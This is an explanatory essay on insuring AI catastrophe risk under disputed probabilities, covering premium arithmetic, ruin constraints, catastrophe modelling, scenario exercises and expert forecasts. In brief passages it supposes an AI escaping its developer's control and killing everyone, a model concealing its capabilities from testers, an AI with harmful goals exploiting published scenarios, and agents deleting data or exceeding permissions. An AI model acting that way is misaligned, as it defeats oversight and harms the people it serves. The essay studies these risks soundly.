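# Can AI Catastrophes Be Insured When Their Probabilities Are Disputed?

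## How insurance works and what a disputed probability changes

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for another party's losses in return for a fixed sum, the premium. To set the premium, the insurer needs some idea of how often losses will happen and how large they will be. For house fires and car crashes, insurers can estimate both from past losses. For catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), they have very little history to use, and experts' estimates of the probability differ by orders of magnitude. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the many businesses that run those models could face claims for such losses. Whether anyone can sell them cover depends partly on the disputed probability and partly on unrelated factors. Separating the two requires some insurance arithmetic.

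### What goes into a premium

Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. Each company's expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is $10,000 a year. An insurer that covers all of them should expect an average of ten losses a year, though some years will have 15 or more. If the losses are independent, meaning that one company's loss doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance of 20 or more in a year is about 1 in 300.

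Insurers work under a ruin constraint, a rule that they hold enough money to keep their yearly chance of insolvency below a set level, such as 1 in 200. Here the insurer needs $19 million. The expected-loss part of the premiums provides $10 million, and shareholders have to put up the other $9 million as capital. If they want a 10 percent return for risking it, that adds $900 to each company's premium. Another $2,000 for expenses brings the premium to $12,900.

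Pooling keeps the capital charge this small. With only ten companies in the pool, the same rule would require enough money for one loss, so the capital would be $90,000 per company instead of $9,000. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, noted that, paradoxical as it seems, an insurer usually becomes more stable as it takes on more of other people's uncertainties.

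Correlated losses, which strike many policies at once, undo this. Suppose that all 1,000 companies run on one AI model, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the model fails and every company loses $1 million together. The expected loss per company is still $10,000. But the insurer now needs $1 billion for the bad year, $990 million of it capital, and the return on that capital alone costs $99,000 per company. The premium rises from $12,900 to $111,000 although nobody has changed their mind about the probability. The example is less artificial than it looks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of the general-purpose models on which other companies build. (Their paper is a proposal for an AI insurance market, and its lead author works for a company in that business.)

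When the probability is disputed, the insurer may charge the wrong price. If losses are independent and the insurer charges for a 1 percent chance when the real chance is 10 percent, it can expect about $100 million of claims but has set aside $19 million. If the real chance is 0.1 percent, each company pays $12,900 to cover an expected loss of $1,000, and the better-informed companies will probably stop buying.

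For the common failure, experts whose probability estimates differ by a factor of ten can disagree about whether a 1-in-200 rule requires the insurer to hold nearly a billion dollars of capital or none. If the probability is 1 in 100, the insurer needs $990 million. If it is 1 in 1,000, the insurer could hold nothing against the event and still satisfy the rule, because the event is less likely than the insolvency the rule allows.

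An insurer can also limit how much it stands to lose. A policy limit caps what it will pay under one policy. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) collected 994 cyber losses, the largest of which was $13 billion, but a limit of $50 million would have covered 92 percent of the cases in full. An exclusion removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover, and some insurers now exclude AI. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers. Berliner explains that an insurer that uses reinsurance to bring its probability of ruin below a fixed level can write new policies until it is back at that level. All three methods reduce the size of the insurer's loss, so insurers can use them even when the probability is unclear. The buyer still bears any loss above the limit or within an exclusion.

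First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, as when a company's coding agent deletes the company's database. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others. Air Canada had a small liability loss when it had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In an AI catastrophe, most of the harm would probably fall on people who have no contract with the developer, so liability cover matters more. It is also harder to price, because the insurer has to estimate both the chance of the harm and the chance that a court holds the policyholder responsible, and the parties can disagree about either.

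### Berliner's criteria of insurability

In a 1982 book, Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company, set out nine conditions for calling a risk insurable, and researchers still apply them to new markets. The table below lists the conditions as summarized by Biener and colleagues. The last column shows which ones depend on a known probability of loss.

| Criterion | Requirement | Does it rest on a known probability? |
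|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable | Predictability does, independence does not |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive it | No |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | No, only on the size of losses that occur |
| Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year | Yes |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive | No |
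| Premium | Recovers the insurer's costs and is affordable | Yes |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Not directly |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with social values | No |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | No |

Policyholders tend to take less care once they have cover, which is called moral hazard, and the riskiest customers tend to buy the most cover, which is called adverse selection. Both problems would still exist if everyone agreed on the average probability.

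Knowing the probability of a loss bears directly on only three of the nine insurability criteria, and evidence from cyber insurance suggests that failing the others can do as much harm. Biener and colleagues found that neither the maximum nor the average cyber loss was an obstacle. The obstacles were interrelated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry, and only the scarcity of data is a problem about probability. But not knowing the probability can also make it harder to meet the criterion on cover limits. Because insurers were unsure what the average loss would be, they set high deductibles (the part of each loss that the buyer bears) and low limits, which left the policies of little value to the companies they were meant for.

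*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using a condensed form of Berliner's list. It concludes that the clearest new problem is that many policyholders depend on the same few models, so their losses are not independent, as in the $111,000 case above. The evidence is mostly insurers' public materials, which show what insurers advertise but not what they would pay.

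Berliner's list also leads to some wrong predictions. Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, calls the actuarial view too narrow and gives good counterexamples. Insurers covered the failure of the Ariane V satellite launcher when no data on it existed, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster. But nobody sells cover against divorce, although pooling would work well enough there. Gollier defines a risk as uninsurable when no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller. This seems the better test for AI, because a disputed probability affects the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept, which determine whether both can benefit. Berliner's list remains useful for finding what else affects those two prices.

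### Four kinds of uncertainty

Someone who says the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown could mean several things, each of which affects an insurance contract differently.

When a probability is known, only the outcome is uncertain. Life insurance is the standard case. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a founding work on the economics of uncertainty, Knight (1921) thought that two healthy people in similar circumstances had chances of death about as close to objectively equal as anything in nature.

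An estimate is imprecise when the experts agree on a range but none of them would defend a single figure within it. For example, they might all put the yearly probability of the common model failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The buyer and the insurer then share the same uncertainty, although the insurer may well charge extra for it.

Conflicting estimates differ from a single imprecise estimate, even when both cover the same range. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100, each thinks the other is mistaken, and at least one of them is wrong. A buyer who trusts one expert and an insurer who trusts the other will value the same policy differently. This can prevent a sale if the insurer trusts the higher estimate, or lead to one if the buyer does.

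Last, events that nobody has thought of have no probability estimate at all. Knight recognized that some events are so unexpected that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment. If a policy lists the causes it covers, the buyer bears the loss from such an event. If it covers every cause except those listed, the insurer bears the loss, having charged nothing for the risk. Insurers discovered this after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which caused losses under policies whose drafters had not had cyberattacks in mind.

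### Knight's distinction and the subjectivist reply

Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any others that no such group exists. In one of his examples of risk, a champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst can treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like labour. Insurance likewise lets people with only one house to lose replace a possible large loss with a fixed cost. On this view, a first AI catastrophe is uncertainty, and an insurer would seem to have no basis for pricing it.

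Subjectivists reply that anyone who names a price acts as if they had assigned a probability, an idea that Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later developed into a theory of probability. Ignoring expenses and capital, an insurer willing to cover a $1 million loss for $5,000 acts as if the chance of that loss is at most 1 in 200, whatever it says about the evidence.

Knight had already conceded much of this. The seventh chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* describes a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. If he has to bet, he must treat the chances as even, although a better-informed man knows that they are three to one. Knight also knew that Lloyd's underwriters insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation, and against bad weather in places without weather records. He thought that premiums on even the oddest policies would cover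 the losses if the estimates were competent and conservative, because mistakes about unrelated ventures tend to cancel out.

The subjectivists are right about prices, and Knight more or less agrees. But mistakes cancel out only across many separate guesses, none of which could ruin the insurer if wrong. Underwriters who misjudged a coronation could make the money back on other policies, but an insurer that misjudged an AI catastrophe could not if the losses exceeded its capital. Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake.

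He also doubted that uniqueness was the main obstacle. He thought the typical uninsurable business risk was the businessman's own judgment, because an outsider can neither observe nor control it and it carries moral hazard. A frontier developer's decision that a new model is safe enough to release looks very much like this kind of risk.

### Three sizes of catastrophe

How much a disputed probability matters depends on the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for losses below roughly $50 billion, and they think catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. They compare these to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software stopped computers around the world and cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. An AI equivalent would be a defective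 update to a model that thousands of companies use for orders and payments, which then stop for several days. The private market has enough money to cover losses of this size, and there are near precedents to argue from, so a dispute about the probability may decide whether a policy gets sold.

Societal-scale losses fall above the line. They could occur, for example, if a terrorist group released a pathogen that it made with an AI model's help. Trout and colleagues put United States losses at roughly $150 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at $20 trillion for COVID-19. An insurance policy would not cover all of these losses, since deaths and destroyed property made up only about $56 billion of the 2001 figure. Private insurers could not pay for a pandemic even if every expert agreed on its probability. The dispute still matters to a government that agrees to cover such losses,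 because it must decide what to charge and how much care to require in return.

Some losses would destroy the institutions that are supposed to pay for them. An AI system would cause such losses if it pursued goals its developer did not intend, escaped the developer's control, and killed everyone or left survivors without courts, banks or a working currency. This category differs from the one below it because nobody remains to pay or collect a claim, not because the losses exceed some dollar figure. Agreement about the probability would not change that. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure extinction, but they suggest that covering smaller losses correlated with it may help to control the risk. That argument depends on someone's estimate of the smaller losses.

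Calling the probability "disputed" is incomplete without saying who disputes it. A developer may think a loss is far less likely than its insurer does, or the insurer's own advisers may disagree with one another. The developer and insurer may also agree on a price, only for a reinsurer or regulator to reject the probability the insurer used to decide how much capital to hold. The question for a loss of a given size is whose probability estimate is disputed, who disputes it, and whether the cover would exist if they agreed.

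## How insurers and AI developers form beliefs about rare losses

An insurer normally starts with its own claims when it estimates a probability. To price motor cover, it takes its claims from the last several years, adjusts them for inflation and for changes in the number of cars, and calculates an average cost per car. This works when losses are frequent and next year is much like the last few. For catastrophes, 20 years of claims may contain one event or none, so the insurer can't tell from them whether the risk is small or whether it has been lucky.

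### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

Several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992. According to Dietz and Niehörster (2019), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, they failed mainly because they had relied on loss data from the previous two decades, which were quiet. An average of 1.5 intense hurricanes a year formed in the Atlantic between 1971 and 1991, compared with 2.2 a year between 1944 and 1991. An insurer that took the quiet years as typical would have underestimated the frequency by about a third. That error alone would probably not have ruined many companies, but the value and vulnerability of insured property were changing over the same years, so old claims were also a poor guide to the size of new losses.

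Partly because of Andrew, insurers turned to catastrophe models, which simulate the causes of losses instead of extrapolating from past claims. A hurricane model generates thousands of artificial storms, with frequencies based on meteorology and the historical record. For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at each insured building, the resulting damage, and the claims due under the policy terms. Ranking the simulated years by total claims gives, for example, the loss the insurer should expect to exceed once in 250 years, even though no insurer has 250 years of claims data.

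Disputes over rare losses continued after the models were introduced. Estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane, reported in 2014, ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion, and the three leading model companies disagreed about both the average and the range. If insurers had $100 billion available for Florida, they could cover that loss by the lowest estimate but not by the highest.

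Two cases from Dietz and Niehörster show where such differences come from. For property in Florida, the models gave different estimates of how often hurricanes occur. For property in Dominica, Dietz and Niehörster assumed a single estimate of hurricane activity and still got conflicting losses, because the quality of the buildings was uncertain. An insurer of AI risks has both problems, since it doesn't know how often a widely used model will fail or how badly customers will suffer when it does. Hurricanes are among the best-studied perils, and models of them can still differ nearly threefold, so it would be surprising if estimates of AI risk agreed within a factor of three.

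An insurer without a usable model can work from a scenario instead. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe an annual US Treasury exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017, when more than 700 companies may have taken part. Lloyd's of London runs its own scenario exercises, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. The Treasury's exercise has produced loss estimates as large as $240 billion or more, for an attack on nuclear power plants. But these estimates mainly cover how much insurers would lose in an attack, not how likely the attack is.

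Outsiders also influence the estimate an insurer uses. The European Union's Solvency II rules limit an insurer's probability of ruin, so the regulator has to accept the figures behind the insurer's capital. Rating agencies, which grade insurers' ability to pay claims, apply their own capital tests, and a downgrade can drive customers away. Competition also affects pricing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) notes that critics of insurers as private regulators can point to cases in which insurers underpriced risks to gain market share. A quoted price is therefore weak evidence of what the underwriter believes. Honest mistakes can also lead to underpricing, because if ten insurers make independent errors about the same risk, the cheapest quote will probably come from one that underestimated it.

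### What replaces claims history for AI

Incident records are the obvious substitute for claims data. Public databases collect reports of AI failures, many of them from the press, and these help insurers assess small, frequent losses, such as those caused by a chatbot's false promises. But the databases rarely show how many systems ran without trouble, so insurers usually cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

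The loss record contains almost no information about how likely catastrophes are. Suppose AI has been in wide use for four years without causing a $100 billion loss. If the yearly chance of such a loss were 1 percent, the probability of four years without one would be 96 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, it would be 99.6 percent. Experts who believe either figure have therefore seen about what they expected. Even a yearly chance of 50 percent would produce four years without such a loss one time in 16.

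Simulated tests are the nearest thing to a catastrophe model. Developers and government institutes test whether a model can help to design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise by the research organization RAND in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. RAND published that result in 2024, and the models it tested are long out of date. Testers also find only what they think to look for, and a model might conceal what it can do.

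Even a perfect test would supply only part of what an insurer needs to estimate the yearly chance of an attack. The insurer would need to know how many people will try, how much the model improves their chances, and how often the safeguards fail. Tests help estimate the second number and, to some extent, the third. If each number is uncertain by a factor of ten, multiplying the three highest values gives an estimate a thousand times larger than multiplying the three lowest, which is one way careful people can disagree by orders of magnitude.

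### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose dark speculation, a method that combines scenario writing with underwriting. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined in detail, and those that nobody has imagined. Claims data cover only the first group. The method is meant to move events out of the last group and quantify them.

An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes the scenarios. A separate community of underwriters assesses them. Each round has six steps:

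1. The agency writes a scenario as a chain of events, specifying who does what at each stage.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the scenario is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for kinds of catastrophe that have already happened, using any new events.
4. The agency multiplies each scenario's probability by its cost and adds the results to the expected loss from known kinds of catastrophe.
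5. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another scenario and starts again, until a further round would cost more than it is worth.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for lethal compounds that are cheap to make from available ingredients. He makes five vials of a nerve agent in a laboratory and, on a winter morning, leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. His gloves and mask don't look suspicious in the cold, and 5,000 people ride in the cars before the system shuts down. Describing each step also shows where someone could stop the attack, for instance by monitoring the AI model for such requests and then checking laboratories for missing materials.

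Suppose that the underwriters give this a 1 in 2,000 chance per year and a cost of $10 billion. (These figures are only for illustration.) The scenario then adds $5 million to the yearly expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues also derive how much an analyst who skips the exercise would miss:

missed expected loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the scenario's yearly frequency, ξ is its average cost, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. If π is 20 percent, the analyst misses $4 million of the $5 million.

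Separating the people who write disaster scenarios from the underwriters is meant to prevent panic. Writers who have just described a disaster vividly may well overestimate its likelihood, while underwriters who had no part in writing it can assign it a frequency close to zero. In the paper's model, this helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are equally anxious, their estimates could lead a regulator to delay or prohibit a technology without good reason.

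The method might not settle a dispute about probability. The Treasury exercise that inspired it is a precedent for estimating the size of losses, which is easier than estimating their probability. The paper concedes that estimates for imagined catastrophes can't be checked against real outcomes, but it still assumes that the underwriters' errors average zero. Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers tended to be wrong in the same direction because they had relied on the same quiet decades.

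The detail in the scenarios also creates a problem. The chance of an attack on particular subway lines on a particular morning is practically zero, so each scenario has to represent a class of similar attacks, and someone must decide how broad that class is. Carpenter and colleagues add that their model assumes catastrophes occur independently, though real ones may cluster. They also note that an AI system with harmful goals might read the published scenarios and choose something else. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would limit how much insurers could learn from one another.

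Dark speculation looks more promising for working out how large a loss could be, and which policies it would hit at once, than for agreeing on how likely the loss is. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

### Estimates without a single probability

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether experts should have to give a single probability. It uses the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, the person might say 1/3, assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. But they can be sure only that between one and four of the six sides have stars, so the probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure the Belief in a star and the upper figure its Plausibility. The gap between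 them measures the person's ignorance, and it closes once they have seen all six sides.

For AI, CSET would have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against any risk. Suppose an underwriter gives one risk a Belief of 0.9 percent and a Plausibility of 1.1 percent, and another a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 5 percent. If asked for a single number, the underwriter might say 1 percent for both. The insurer would then not know that further research could change the second estimate a great deal but the first very little.

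This seems to improve how experts report what they know. But the insurer still has to set a price and, as subjectivists would point out, any price it quotes will imply a particular probability within the gap. A wide gap is more useful as a reason to commission research or lower the policy limit than as a guide to what to charge.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

An insurer that wants a probability can still find many forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. All three groups estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

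Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. In this Delphi survey, experts gave anonymous estimates with reasons, read one another's, and could then revise their own. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of such an outcome within five years was at least 10 percent, assuming no new safeguards.

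The table converts some of these forecasts to yearly rates on the assumption that the rate is constant. If *p* is the probability over *n* years, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

| Event and period | Source and group | Forecast | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 62% | 3.9% |
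| Same | Same, median superforecaster | 70% | 4.8% |
| Same | Same, general public | 35% | 1.7% |
| Catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 2025–2030 | Saeri and colleagues, mean of experts | 21% | 4.6% |
| AI-related death of over 10% of humanity by 2030, if AI progress is slow | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Same, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 1% | 0.2% |

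The constant rate is a fair approximation for the first question. The experts thought that, if the event happened by 2050, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. That works out to about 3 percent a year at first, 5 percent in the early 2030s and 4 percent after that.

An insurer should still not use these rates to set a premium. At $10 million per death, a figure commonly used in cost-benefit analysis, 50 deaths come to $500 million, which is one two-hundredth of the other threshold, $100 billion. The forecast doesn't show which of the two thresholds the experts had in mind. Insurers can pay for an accident that kills 50 people, but $100 billion is about twice the loss at which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private cover to run out. The forecasters also considered military systems among the likelier causes, and insurers generally exclude war.

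The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The institute's experts gave about a 15 percent chance by 2031 to an event that could kill as few as 50 people. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21 percent chance over a similar period to something that sounds far worse, from only one of 24 kinds of risk. Intangible harms explain some of the difference. Averaging may explain more, because Saeri and colleagues report means. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says 91 percent, the mean is 10 percent but the median is 1 percent. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

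Their severity scale classes financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion as severe and losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. Another drawback for insurers is that it has no clear category for losses in between, the range in which the private market would come under strain.

Few forecasts cover losses that insurers could easily pay. One small play-money market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, gave a 71 percent chance of an incident costing $1 billion or 100 lives by the end of 2030. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that probability estimates depend heavily on how severe a loss must be to count.

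Forecasters agree much more about losses that someone already counts. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. The probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. An insurer that relies on such a forecast first has to judge how fast AI will advance.

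Experts and superforecasters also seem to disagree more about larger losses. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. On the 2026 question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts. The comparison is loose, since the panels and causes differ. But in a forum discussion of *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive described the two groups as relatively aligned so far on AI's biological and cybersecurity risks. If this is right, the two groups disagree least about some of the losses that insurers care about most.

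Groups can have similar median forecasts even when the members of each group disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An insurer that consults such a panel therefore gets imprecise estimates that also conflict with one another.

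Exchanging arguments has done little to reduce disagreement about the largest AI risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI started roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither side moved substantially. The study also looked for questions that would be resolved soon and might change people's minds, but the answer to one of the best would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer on whether AI would do severe damage at some time in the next thousand years (30 percent versus 40 percent), but insurance policies don't cover such long periods.

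All of these groups could also be wrong about the rarest events. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very low probabilities, so the figures could be too high or too low.

### What developers believe

A frontier developer has evidence that the panels lack. It knows how its unreleased models did in tests, how often its safeguards fail, and what has gone wrong when its own staff used the models. Some of this information is private, which can obstruct a sale even when nobody is biased. This information also changes what developers do. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit recount that the announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026 led other leading developers to put tighter restrictions on their own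 models. But a developer's tests, like everyone else's, show only what a model can do, and the developer must still guess how often that will lead to a loss.

Lab leaders' public warnings about imminent superintelligence concern how capable AI will become, and insurers can't convert them into a yearly chance of losing a given sum. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of these warnings.

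Trout argues that developers probably underestimate their risks. He expects overconfidence, availability bias (judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) and the winner's curse to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner's curse means that the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated its value most. Similarly, the people who build a risky technology may be those who most underestimate its danger. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article, but his proposal for compulsory insurance is more persuasive if developers are overconfident.

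Most of the evidence for such biases comes from people who are neither insurers nor AI developers. Surveys by the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues in the 1970s found that many American households in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, although the government subsidized it. In laboratory experiments published by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey in 1993, some participants who faced a 1 percent chance of a loss would pay nothing for cover, while others would pay several times the expected loss. This suggests that some people neglect small probabilities and others exaggerate them. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported in 1988 that 81 percent of almost 3,000 new business owners gave themselves at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and a third were certain of it. The owners were less hopeful about other businesses like their own.

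Frontier developers do not seem to neglect catastrophic risk the way a household without flood insurance may never think about floods, since they employ people to look for catastrophic failures. Excessive optimism about their own company is more plausible. Several founders can each sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that their own laboratory is the most careful, though at most one of them can be right about the laboratory. People who think their employer is making things worse are also more likely to leave, so those who remain to negotiate with an insurer may be the more confident ones. These arguments do not establish the size of the bias in AI companies, which could be anything from negligible to very large.

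The evidence applies better to the ordinary businesses that use AI models. Most of them have no team that studies catastrophic failures, so in this respect they are more like the general public, who put the chance of a major AI-driven event at 35 percent when experts put it at 62 percent. If businesses share the public's estimate, an insurer that relies on experts would think they undervalue cover. The survey probably understates the problem, because it makes people consider a risk that they might otherwise ignore.

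An insurer cannot infer a developer's beliefs about catastrophe risk from how much cover it buys. Trout points out that a company may own too little to pay for the harm it could cause, or may expect the government to rescue it, and that competition for market share discourages spending on safety. Such a developer could estimate the probability very well and still decline to insure. Its internal forecasts would be better evidence. If it has recorded how often it expects its safeguards to fail or its agents to exceed their permissions, an insurer can compare those predictions with what happened. Small failures are common enough for this to work within a year or two, although a developer that predicts them well could still be wrong about catastrophic ones.

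## What an uncertain probability does to the premium

An insurer has to turn forecasts of AI losses into a price. An uncertain probability can raise that price even if the insurer doesn't mind the uncertainty. The usual explanation for a high price, which has some experimental support, is that insurers dislike the unknown and charge extra for it.

### Why pooling does not remove the uncertainty

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes, each of which may suffer a $100,000 loss this year. One modelling firm puts the yearly probability at 0.5 percent and another puts it at 2 percent, and the insurer thinks the two are equally likely to be right. Its average estimate is 1.25 percent, so it should expect 12.5 losses. If the insurer knew that 1.25 percent was correct, and the losses were independent, the standard deviation of the number of losses would be about 3.5. But because either firm could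 be right, the insurer will probably have either around 5 losses or around 20, and the standard deviation is about 8.3.

In general, if *n* policies share an unknown probability *p*, the variance of the average loss (here, the fraction of homes that suffer one) is

variance = E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n* + Var(*p*)

where E means the average over the values that *p* might have. The first term comes from luck, and it shrinks as the insurer adds policies. The second comes from not knowing *p*, and it stays the same however many policies the insurer sells. With 1,000 homes, it already accounts for over 80 percent of the variance.

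The premium rises because the insurer needs more capital. To keep its chance of ruin to 1 in 200, the insurer would need enough money for 22 losses if it knew the probability and 31 if it didn't. If capital costs 10 percent a year, holding it adds $95 per home in the first case and $185 in the second, on top of an expected loss of $1,250. With 100,000 homes, the charge falls to about $9 if the insurer knows the probability but only to about $85 if it doesn't.

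*Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) gives a smaller example. Two experts put the chance of a loss at 10 and 30 percent, and an insurer that trusts them equally sells two policies. The chance that both policies pay is 5 percent, compared with 4 percent if the insurer knew the probability was 20 percent. With only one policy, the disagreement would make no difference, because the chance of a claim would be 20 percent either way.

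The same is true of a group of policies that always pay out together. Uncertainty about *p* therefore adds to the insurer's risk when customers have losses separately, such as when companies' chatbots make false promises at an unmeasured rate. It doesn't add risk in this way when one model failure affects every customer at once. The insurer then needs to know only whether the failure will happen, and the average of the experts' probabilities is the best available estimate of how likely that is.

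The extra charge for the homes should not last long. Five losses are easy to distinguish from 20, so after a year of claims the insurer can usually tell which firm was right. An insurer of AI systems may not get this benefit. Trout and colleagues point out that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the systems will have changed.

### The ruin constraint and a $2 billion policy

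An insurer that wants the highest expected profit, but must also satisfy a ruin constraint, can set its premium by a simple rule. Leaving out expenses, the rule is

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital

The extra capital is the amount that the ruin constraint requires with the new policy, minus the amount that it required before.

Suppose an insurer's only policy pays a frontier developer's liabilities of $2 billion if a defined AI catastrophe occurs, and nothing otherwise. Capital costs the insurer 10 percent a year, and its ruin limit is 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent.

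| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Capital required | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| 0.4% | $8 million | None | $8 million |
| 0.6% | $12 million | $2 billion | $212 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $2 billion | $220 million |
| 6% | $120 million | $2 billion | $320 million |

(The rule treats the whole $2 billion as capital. Counting the premium towards it would lower the larger figures a little.)

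When the probability rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the premium rises from $2 million to $220 million, a 110-fold increase. As in the earlier example of a shared model failure, nearly all of the increase comes from the cost of the capital that the ruin constraint starts to require at 0.5 percent. How much a dispute matters therefore depends on whether the estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.5 percent. If one expert says 0.4 percent and another says 0.6 percent, the second estimate implies a premium more than 26 times the first. Raising the estimate tenfold from 0.6 to 6 percent increases the premium by only about half.

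A sensible buyer should not welcome the $2 million price, because the insurer has no capital behind the policy and would certainly fail if the catastrophe happened. The insurer satisfies the rule only because the rule limits how often an insurer fails, but not how badly.

A buyer or regulator could instead require someone to set aside the full $2 billion, whatever the probability. Catastrophe bonds work this way, and Trout and colleagues give this as the reason the bonds cost so much. If capital cost 10 percent, the premium would be $202 million at a probability of 0.1 percent and $220 million at 1 percent, so a tenfold disagreement about the probability would change the premium by only 9 percent. The cost of capital would matter far more, since halving it to 5 percent would lower the two premiums to $102 million and $120 million.

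The jump is smaller if the insurer has a larger portfolio. Suppose it already covers nine other catastrophes, each with a $2 billion limit and a 1 percent chance, and independent of one another and of the AI catastrophe. Even if the AI policy also has a 1 percent chance of paying, the chance that two or more of the ten pay in the same year is 0.43 percent. The $2 billion the insurer already holds is therefore enough for all ten. The AI policy needs no extra capital, so its premium is $2 million if its chance of paying is 0.1 percent, or $20 million if the chance is 1 percent, plus whatever share of the existing capital cost the insurer assigns to it.

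Adding an eleventh policy with a 1 percent chance of a claim would make the required capital jump again, by another $2 billion, because it would raise the probability of two claims above 1 in 200. An insurer with thousands of smaller policies avoids such jumps. Its possible losses cover a continuous range, so each new policy raises the required capital only slightly.

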